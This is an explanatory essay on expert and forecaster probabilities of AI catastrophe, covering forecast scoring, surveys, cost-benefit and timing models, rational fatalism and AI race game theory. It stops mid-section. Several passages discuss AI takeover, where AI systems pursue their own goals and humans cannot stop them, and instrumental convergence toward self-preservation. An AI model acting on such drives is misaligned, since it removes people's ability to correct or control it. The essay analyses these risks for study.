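# Calibrated estimates of AI catastrophe risk: when they produce caution and when they produce fatalism

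## Calibration and the ways an estimate can change a decision

Many of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe it could end in disaster for humanity, and a good number have said how likely they think this is. Such a disaster, or AI catastrophe, may be human extinction, mass death or a lasting loss of human control. A person's overall probability of one, averaged over whatever the world may do to prevent it, is half-jokingly called P(doom).

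Someone who learns the true odds of an AI catastrophe may become more careful, but may also carry on as before, take new risks, or give up. Those who worry about AI often hope that executives and officials with accurate beliefs about the danger would slow down, test more and accept less profit. That hope assumes that people can arrive at accurate probabilities and that accurate probabilities make them careful, but the second assumption does not follow from the first.

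### Scoring a forecast

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going and what would follow, and wondered what the word "expert" could mean. Tetlock later collected experts' forecasts and scored them against events. Among other things, such scoring measures calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen.

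The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which bears the name of the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the result. The score is the average over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A score of zero is perfect, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%. Suppose ten ships sail and one sinks. Anna gave every ship a 10% chance of sinking, so her score is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01)/10, or 0.09. Ben gave every ship 50% and scores 0.25. Carla gave 50% to two ships, one of which sank, and 0% to the other eight, so she scores 0.05. Good calibration is only part of being a good forecaster. Anna and Carla are both perfectly calibrated, but Carla's forecasts are more useful to an insurer because she knew something about which ships were likely to sink.

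Checking calibration takes many forecasts and many outcomes. An AI catastrophe has never happened, and the worst kind can happen only once. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance in the coming year and another gives it 1%. If none occurs, the first had assigned that result a probability of 90% and the second 99%, so the evidence favors the second by only 1.1 to 1. If one does occur, the evidence favors the first by ten to one, but there may be no survivors to compare the forecasts. Forecasts of rare events are hard to score even when the events can repeat. A hundred independent trials will pass without an accident about 90% of the time if the risk per trial is 0.1%, and about 37% of the time if it is 1%.

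We can check a forecaster's record on ordinary questions and then trust that the skill carries over to other kinds, but it is unclear how far it does. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, but researchers don't yet know how this success declines on other kinds of questions.

### How far the estimates differ

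In the largest survey of the field, conducted in 2023, 2,778 AI researchers answered questions about the technology's long-run effects. Grace and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the exact wording of the survey's main question on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the panel's answers alongside those of four leading AI models.

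Individuals have given bolder estimates. Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Shivaune Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), in Forbes Australia, reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Patel (2026) got a one-year estimate from him in *Paul Christiano*, and EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives a three-year one. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* includes an estimate by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* includes one by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) places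 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at opposite ends of the range.

| Who | Event | Time span | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 (medians) | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | By 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.3%; 2%; 5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
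| Four AI models, September 2026 (medians) | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | Within a year; by 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.01%; 0.47%; 6%; 12.3% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Next year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Patel |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if AI companies take no proactive steps | Three years | Near 50% | EconoTimes |
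| Hinton | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | 20% | Digital Watch |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Human extinction | Next few decades | 25% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Nanda | Human extinction | None stated | At least 10% | The Jerusalem Post |
| Yampolskiy | Existential catastrophe | None stated | 99% | Severin Field |
| LeCun | Existential catastrophe | None stated | Effectively zero | Severin Field |

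Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and that humans who tried to stop them would be powerless (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require any deaths. The meaning of Amodei's 25% has shifted in the retelling. He told Axios in September 2025 that things might go "really, really badly", which is vaguer than extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Christiano at 46%, next to a survey figure for extinction. The 46% comes from a 2023 post in which he gave that probability to humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI, 22% to an AI takeover, and 20% to the death of most people. High estimates become common when the threshold for harm is low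 enough. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

Different definitions don't explain the whole gap, though. Christiano's figure for the next twelve months, 10%, is about a thousand times the AI models' figure. If mass death is a reasonably likely result of a takeover, counting only takeovers that cause it might reduce his 10% to a few percent, which would still be several hundred times the models' figure.

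Estimates of extinction risk from AI depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, in answer to nearly the same question researchers were asked in a 2023 survey. People who attend such events are mostly worried about AI already. Wording made less difference to the estimates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 survey used four versions of the extinction question, and that three gave a median of 5% and one gave 10%. Wording had a much larger effect on the dates the same researchers gave. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that their median year moved by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about machines doing human jobs or the full automation of labor. The steady 5% may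 reflect a considered view, or it may be the number people give when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

Experts' estimates of AI risk reflect two different views of what AI is. In a survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found one cluster who saw AI as a controllable tool that people can always switch off, and another who saw it as an agent likely to develop drives of its own. The least concerned were also the least familiar with the safety literature. Only 21% of the whole sample had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. People who already worry are more likely to read about the subject, so the survey doesn't show that reading more would make the skeptics worry. It also had a response rate of 10% and drew most of its safety researchers from a single fellowship.

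The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which published its results in 2023, asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median domain expert said 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions) said 0.38%. One way to choose between the groups is to compare their records on AI questions that have since resolved. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize rank in about 2054. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Lifland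 and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that they had erred in the other direction, with progress at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

This is a reason to discount the lowest estimates somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the risk by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly, so by those figures, anyone who expected slow progress and saw rapid progress should raise their estimate. It does not vindicate the highest estimates, because someone can be right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether it will turn against people.

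### Whether such numbers can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a trustworthy probability needs either a set of similar past cases, such as insurers have for car accidents, or a theory good enough to calculate from, such as astronomers have for asteroids. They say AI catastrophe has neither, so estimates rest on personal judgment, which nobody can test on an event of this kind. In their view, expressing that judgment as a percentage makes speculation look like measurement, and governments should prefer policies that do good even if the risk turns out to be negligible. Hinton partly concedes the point about judgment; he said of his own figures that "these numbers are all just gut feelings".

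The standard reply is that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states it. Suppose that a testing rule would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe whose damage an official values at $100 trillion. The rule pays for itself if the risk exceeds 0.02%. An official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the risk were lower than that, even if they call the risk unknowable. And if the risk is too uncertain for anyone to defend an estimate of 10%, it is also too uncertain for anyone to call it negligible. Hickman, in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, adds that stated probabilities at least let others track who forecasts AI progress well.

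Each side is right about some decisions. Nearly every figure in the table above exceeds 0.02%, so the $10 billion rule passes the cost-benefit test under almost any of the forecasts, and their poor quality hardly matters. A $5 trillion measure with the same effect would pass only if the risk were at least 10%. That decision depends on whether one believes the experts' panel or Christiano, which the available methods cannot settle.

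### What people may do with a new estimate

Better calibration would raise some people's estimates and lower others'. If the evidence, properly weighed, supported 5%, a person who had believed 0.1% would have to raise the estimate fiftyfold, and a person who had believed 90% would have to cut it to an eighteenth. Many people are on each side of 5%. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, while half gave 5% or less on the main question. Anyone who promotes calibration to encourage caution should therefore expect it to reassure some of the people who are now most alarmed. Those people would not necessarily do less as a result, since some of them may have stopped trying because they thought the cause was lost.

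An executive who had put the risk of catastrophe from her company's next AI model at 0.1% and now believes it is 5% may respond with caution, giving something up to lower the risk by delaying the model, testing it more or never releasing it. Or she may accept the new estimate and go ahead, because she thinks the benefits are larger or expects a rival to build the same thing anyway. She may also become fatalistic and do less to prevent the harm because prevention seems to make little difference. The last two responses look the same from outside, but only the fatalist would change course on learning that a precaution works.

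Risk compensation usually begins when the estimated risk falls. For example, a safety team might bring the estimate down from 5% to 1%, and the company might then use the new margin to release sooner or to give the model more freedom. Doing so gives up some of the safety gained, and in a bad case all of it.

The level of risk does not by itself determine which of these responses follows. Two executives may agree that the risk is 5% but disagree about how far a particular action would lower it. If one thinks three months of testing would lower it to 2% and the other thinks it would lower it only to 4.99%, they have good reason to act differently.

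Executives have the most direct control, since they decide what to train, when to release it and how much to spend on testing and security. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take months and possibly a year. Officials can require tests or block a release. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Researchers can choose their projects, speak out or quit, and they have more power when they act together. Christiano told Patel that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

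Voters can do little except reward or punish politicians. A voter who accepts an estimate of 10% therefore has little reason to feel efficacy, the belief that a protective action works and that one can take it. An executive with the same estimate does not have this problem. Slattery, a researcher on an AI risk study described by MIT Sloan, says that the people best placed to reduce the risks are not those most likely to suffer from them, and that competition gives companies and governments little reason to slow down.

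## Theory: one decision-maker weighing risk against benefit

### Level of risk and risk reduction

Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost 100 units and that a pause in AI development would cost 3. Each percentage point of risk then has an expected cost of one unit, so a government that wants the best expected outcome should pause if doing so lowers the risk by more than three points. A pause that cuts the risk from 20% to 10% saves 10 units and is worth the price. A pause that cuts it from 95% to 94% saves only 1 unit, as does one that cuts it from 2% to 1%, so neither is worth it. In general, a precaution pays if

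(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *c*

where *p*₀ is the probability of catastrophe without the precaution, *p*₁ the probability with it, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of the precaution. The difference *p*₀ − *p*₁ is the risk reduction, and the level of risk matters only through it. Someone who thought the risk was 20% and learns that it is 95% does not yet know whether a pause has become a better buy or a worse one.

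Whether a higher risk estimate strengthens the case for caution depends on where the extra risk comes from. If a safety test always halves the risk, it lowers it by 1 percentage point when the risk is 2%, 10 points at 20% and 47.5 points at 95%, so a higher estimate strengthens the case for testing. But suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in two independent ways, and a pause would prevent only one of them, which has a 10% chance of happening. If the other cannot happen, the pause lowers the total risk by 10 points. If the other has a 90% chance, the pause lowers the total by only 1 point, because nine times out of ten a catastrophe would happen anyway. If the pause gives up 3 units of benefit, it stops being worthwhile once the chance of the other catastrophe passes 70%.

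### Rational fatalism

Precautions lose value as unpreventable dangers grow, and a person who gives up on precautions for this reason may be reasoning correctly. Economists call this rational fatalism. Kremer (1996), in *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS*, applied the idea to HIV. A higher risk of infection gives less sexually active people a reason to cut back, but highly active people may cut back only slightly or even take more risks.

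A short derivation shows why. Let *q* be the chance of infection from one exposure, and suppose that a person will have *n* exposures whatever they do. They escape infection from all of these with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. One more exposure makes a difference only if they have escaped so far and this one infects them, so it adds

*q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ

to their total risk. As *q* rises, the first factor grows and the second shrinks. The product peaks at *q* = 1/(*n* + 1) and then falls. For someone with five unavoidable exposures:

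| Risk per exposure (*q*) | Total risk from five exposures | Risk added by a sixth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.226 | 0.039 |
| 1/6 | 0.598 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 0.969 | 0.016 |

Avoiding the sixth exposure does about four times as much good when the risk per exposure is one in six as when it is one in two. The turning point is at a lower risk for people with more exposures. It is just under 5% with 20 unavoidable exposures, and there is no turning point with none. This is why Kremer's two groups respond differently to the same news.

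In *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, Kerwin (2018) likewise finds that fatalism can be rational once the risk of each act passes a threshold. In a 2022 version, which tests the idea in Malawi, Kerwin explains that people who think HIV spreads easily also think they may already have it, so taking one more risk seems to do little extra harm. Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, built a similar model for yes-or-no choices. The more infectious people think a virus is, the more they expect to catch it even if they follow the rules, so the rules seem less worth following.

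The model applies to AI catastrophe only if there are several separate chances of one, such as successive releases of powerful systems, and the decision-maker cannot prevent most of them. A second catastrophe must also add little harm to the first, which is true of extinction but not of an accident that kills a million people. Finally, news that raises the estimated risk from one release must also raise it for the others.

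Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that if each AI release has a 2% chance of ending humanity, extinction is more likely than survival after a few dozen releases. Suppose there will be 36. A company that cancels one of them lowers the total risk by about one percentage point if each release carries a 2% risk, but by less than a hundredth of a point if each carries a 20% risk. A body that could cancel all 36 would lower the total by 52 points at 2% per release and by almost 100 points at 20%. A higher risk estimate can therefore justify fatalism in someone who controls one release and caution in someone who controls all of them.

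The comparison with HIV fails in several ways. A person can be infected without knowing it, but humanity can see that earlier AI releases did not end the world, so past risks give little reason for fatalism now. The formula also treats exposures as independent. If a dangerous flaw in one AI system would also be present in the others, they may all be safe or all be deadly. In the extreme case, canceling one release achieves nothing at any level of risk, while fixing the flaw removes the danger from every release. The formula also counts only whether the catastrophe eventually happens, not when. A ten-year delay gives everyone alive ten more years and gives researchers time to find a remedy, even if the odds look hopeless today.

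### Growth against extinction

When the choice is between building a technology and never building it, refusing reduces the risk by its full amount. It then makes sense to ask how high a risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this limit a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%, as Häggström reports. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) derives such limits from standard economic assumptions.

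In Jones's simplest model, society runs an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption per person by *g* and carries a probability δ of extinction. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × *v* ≤ *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is now about 6. If AI brings growth of 10% a year, the break-even risk is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. At 2% a year society should not start. At 1% it should start and continue until it is so rich that *v* has risen to 10.

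How long it is best to run the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a parameter called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With γ = 1 and an annual risk of 1%, the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2 and the same annual risk, the best policy is to stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk is 4%. Jones calls the annual risks "completely made up", but the examples show that a small error in calibration can reverse the decision when the true risk is near the break-even point.

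A second model replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk taken when AI is adopted. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting. The last two columns cover a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
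|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling. If γ is 2 or more, people in rich countries are already fairly close to it, so even infinite wealth is not worth a large risk of death. The ceiling does not limit the value of living longer. In Jones's model, the value of the future is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the sum of the discount rate and the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers that sum from 2% to 1.5% and raises the value by a third, which alone justifies a risk of up to 25%. Most of the acceptable risk in the "death rate halved" columns therefore comes from longer lives when γ is 2 or 3, and from growth when γ is close to 1.

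Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting until safety research has lowered the risk. He also assumes that a 10% chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and notes that many would disagree. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. A correction to the code in August 2025 showed that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

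### Longer lives against sudden death

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to establish extinction from AI as a subject of study. He now argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today may gain from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, even at substantial risk. Because 170,000 people already die every day, he thinks the choice is more like that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation than like Russian roulette.

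The basic calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, which gives them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if *x* is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

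Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk, but 2.5% of people in the model die each year they wait. The table gives the best delay for different starting risks and annual rates of safety progress, where 10% means the remaining risk falls by a tenth each year.

| Safety progress per year | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
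| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The column for 95% is a striking case of the difference between level and reduction. At the same enormous risk, the best choice is to launch immediately if waiting would not help and to wait more than 15 years if it would help moderately. Bostrom's formula makes the comparison explicit. Waiting pays if

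*p*₀*r* > *m*₀(1 − *p*₀) − *m*₁

where *p*₀ is the initial risk, *r* the rate at which it declines, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. The left side is the risk that a year of waiting removes, and the right side is roughly the share of people who would die that year but would have survived a launch. With a 20% initial risk and 10% progress, the figures are 2.1 and 1.9 points, so a short wait is worthwhile. With a 5% initial risk they are 0.5 and 2.3, so it is not.

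The best launch date also depends on other assumptions. If people discount future years at 3%, they should never launch at a 50% risk that isn't falling. If life after superintelligence is twice as good, they should launch earlier. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study that system. He therefore favors moving quickly to that point and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could push development into secret or military programs, or become permanent, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

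Binder (2021) followed this line of argument earlier in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

### Future generations, consent and the option to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes this focus and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish that analysis first. Commenters on an online version of Bostrom's paper objected that the choice of ethical view settles the answer in advance, and that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have staked humanity on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view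 as a complete ethics but thinks it deserves some weight, and that governments already care far more about living citizens than about people who might exist in distant millennia.

The objection is strongest against people who think extinction would be bad partly because it would prevent all later lives. But giving the future more weight does not always lower the acceptable risk. In Jones's model, it pushes the acceptable risk toward zero if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk for a singularity rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. This is partly because the model fixes the birth rate, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. When Jones instead fixes the number of births each year and doubles everyone's lifespan, the acceptable risk is 50%.

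Consent raises a different problem, because an average gain in life expectancy can hide large losses. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. A company that launches superintelligence chooses for everyone, unlike a patient who chooses an operation for themselves. Häggström grants that giving each person a veto would in effect ban any large project, and asks instead for the informed agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answers that one can work out the tradeoffs without deciding who should make the choice, which defends the calculation but does not entitle a company to act on it.

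Häggström also doubts the model's assumption about what people want, because many care about their children's future or the survival of humanity and would not accept a large risk of extinction in return for a thousand years of life. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since the young also want their parents to live.

Another reason to wait is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. A society can launch after a delay, but it cannot undo a fatal launch. Bostrom includes some of this value by allowing safety tests, so that people launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails. How much the tests are worth depends on what one hopes to save. With his figures and a 20% risk, launching now gives people an average of 1,120 years of life. Suppose a year of testing would reveal for certain whether the system is deadly but could not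 repair it. Waiting would then give people only about 1,101 years, because 2.5% of them would die in the meantime and being spared a deadly launch would give the others just 40 more years. If researchers could also repair the system, the average would rise to about 1,366 years. Someone who cares about future generations would value the test even without a repair, because avoiding a deadly launch would save humanity's entire future.

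### Disagreements about probability and about values

Better forecasts could in principle settle the disputes over how likely a catastrophe is, how quickly safety research lowers the risk, whether AI would greatly extend life, and whether a pause would hold. They could not settle how much weight to give people who don't yet exist, or whether a majority may risk the lives of those who object. Economists can estimate the curvature of well-being from how people behave when they face ordinary risks, but using that estimate to judge how bad extinction would be is a moral choice.

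Jones's limits depend heavily on these judgments. If AI only speeds up growth, the median AI researcher's 5% for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment is almost exactly at the limit for γ = 2 and well above the limit for γ = 3. If AI would halve the death rate, the limits rise to 29% and 26.5%, above even Amodei's 25%. Someone who holds Amodei's estimate and expects AI to halve the death rate could therefore go ahead without misjudging the probability. Repeating the 25% would not change their mind, but evidence that a delay would substantially lower the risk might.

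## Theory: rivals who share the risk

### The replacement argument

AI developers rarely choose between a dangerous technology and none at all, because others are trying to build the same thing. Some conclude that holding back would be pointless. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, sums up this replacement argument as "if we don't build it, then they will". Spelled out, it needs four premises:

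1. If I abstain, a rival will build the technology.
2. The rival's version will be at least as dangerous as mine.
3. If I build, my version will take the place of the rival's, and my entry will not make anyone hurry.
4. Nothing else I could do, such as bargaining for a joint halt, would lower the risk more.

Suppose that my system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and my rival's carries 20%. If I abstain, the rival builds with probability *r*, so the risk is 0.2*r*. If I build, the risk is 0.1, so building is safer only if *r* exceeds 0.5. If my entry starts a race in which I cut tests to stay ahead, and this raises the risk to 18%, *r* must exceed 0.9. If both systems are used and fail independently, the original risks of 10% and 20% combine to 28%, and building is never safer, even if I am certain the rival will build.

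In general, building is safer if *r* is greater than the risk when I build divided by the risk when only the rival does. Only this ratio matters, so a lab that learns that both systems are twice as dangerous as it thought has no new reason to stop. It does have a new reason if both risks turn out to be 10 points higher, rising from 10% and 20% to 20% and 30%, because *r* must then exceed two thirds, up from one half.

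A lab that also wants the profits will build at a lower *r*. Suppose it loses 100 units in a catastrophe and gains 3 from building. With the original risks, building is the better choice once *r* passes 0.35. Doubling both risks raises that threshold to 0.425, so a lab that puts *r* at 0.4 would build on the lower estimate and abstain on the higher one. Accurate estimates of the danger can therefore restrain a self-interested lab, but only if it has real doubts about whether its rival will build.

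The premise about relative danger is easy to get wrong. Two labs may each believe that their own system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the other's carries 20%, but they cannot both be right. If both systems carry 15%, building would be safer only if *r* exceeded 1, which is impossible. In this case, better-calibrated labs would reject the argument for building, even though their average estimate of risk would still be 15%.

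### When rivals reason the same way

The relevant *r* is the probability that the rival builds after seeing me abstain, which may be well below the probability that it builds when it expects me to build. Suppose these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.95. A lab that uses 0.95 puts the risk from abstaining at 19%, above the 10% risk from building, so it builds. If it used 0.4, the risk from abstaining would be 8%, and it would abstain. If both labs use the higher figure, both build, and each takes the other's decision to build as proof that it was right.

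Restraint looks more hopeless as the number of rivals grows. If five other labs would each build with probability 0.3, independently, the chance that at least one builds is 83%. But labs that watch one another do not decide independently, and a joint commitment could lower all five probabilities at once.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, dispute the usual estimate of *r* for governments. They argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking a race by acting as though China were.

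People often call such a race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It could instead be a coordination game, in which each side would rather stop if the other stops. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed this second preference in January 2026, when he said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that the size of the danger can determine which game two firms are in. Each firm keeps going regardless of its rival when the risk is low relative to the profits from further development, but when the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other does.

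### Information about rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

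Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut does harm only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, so it costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. More teams and more enmity lower safety, and a larger *μ* raises it, because a team gains less by skimping when skill counts for more.

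If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake the leader, the second team must choose a safety level Δ lower than the leader's. It would then get *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, which is just low enough to make overtaking not worth the danger, so there is hardly any safety when the lead is narrow.

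In the remaining case each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take large risks, since they were unlikely to win by being careful. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
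| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing more about rivals is usually more dangerous because teams can see when a small cut in safety would decide the race. When skill matters a great deal, two teams will still sometimes be closely matched but will seldom both be weak, so full information is the most dangerous condition in the third row.

All these teams are perfectly calibrated, in that they know exactly how much risk each level of safety carries. In the top row, where neither team knows its own strength, the two teams still accept an even chance of disaster. Each expects a payoff of 0.25. Both would expect 0.5 if they agreed on complete safety, but they have no way to enforce that agreement.

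The model assumes that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) include chance in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model of two states, a lead of *d* multiplies the leader's odds of winning by e^(*md*), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever the lead, so neither gains by cutting corners on safety.

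Public information then has two opposite effects. States compete less if they discover a wide gap between them, but sacrifice safety to get ahead if they discover they are close. With high enmity and a moderate value of skill, the second effect outweighs the first only if *m* is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives a 95% chance. In less decisive races, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy.

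Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate each combination with a historical case. The United States learned from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 that it was narrowly behind, and sped up its own satellite program. In the missile race of the same years, the Soviet Union boasted of missiles it did not have. American planners, who could not check, believed they were far behind and built rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The cases make the mechanisms plausible, but they do not test the model, because the four were picked to fit its four combinations. In an online summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

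Models also differ on whether close races are more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models rivals that can learn over time and catch up. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the one behind is fairly capable, it takes safety risks because it cannot win otherwise, and the danger falls if it catches up. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) showed a similar tendency.

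### Information about the hazard

News about a technology's dangers changes what every competitor stands to lose, while news about a rival's progress changes what each can gain by taking a given risk.

Stafford and colleagues show how learning that a technology is less dangerous can make disaster more likely. In each period of their model, two states may wait, use a weaker version of a technology that they understand well, or use the most powerful version they can build. In one example with fairly low enmity, the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state tries to use it. If the powerful version's risk is above about 20%, neither state uses it before mastering it. Until then, they wait when one is ahead and use the weaker version when they are level. If the powerful version's risk is below about 17%, both use it immediately, whatever their positions.

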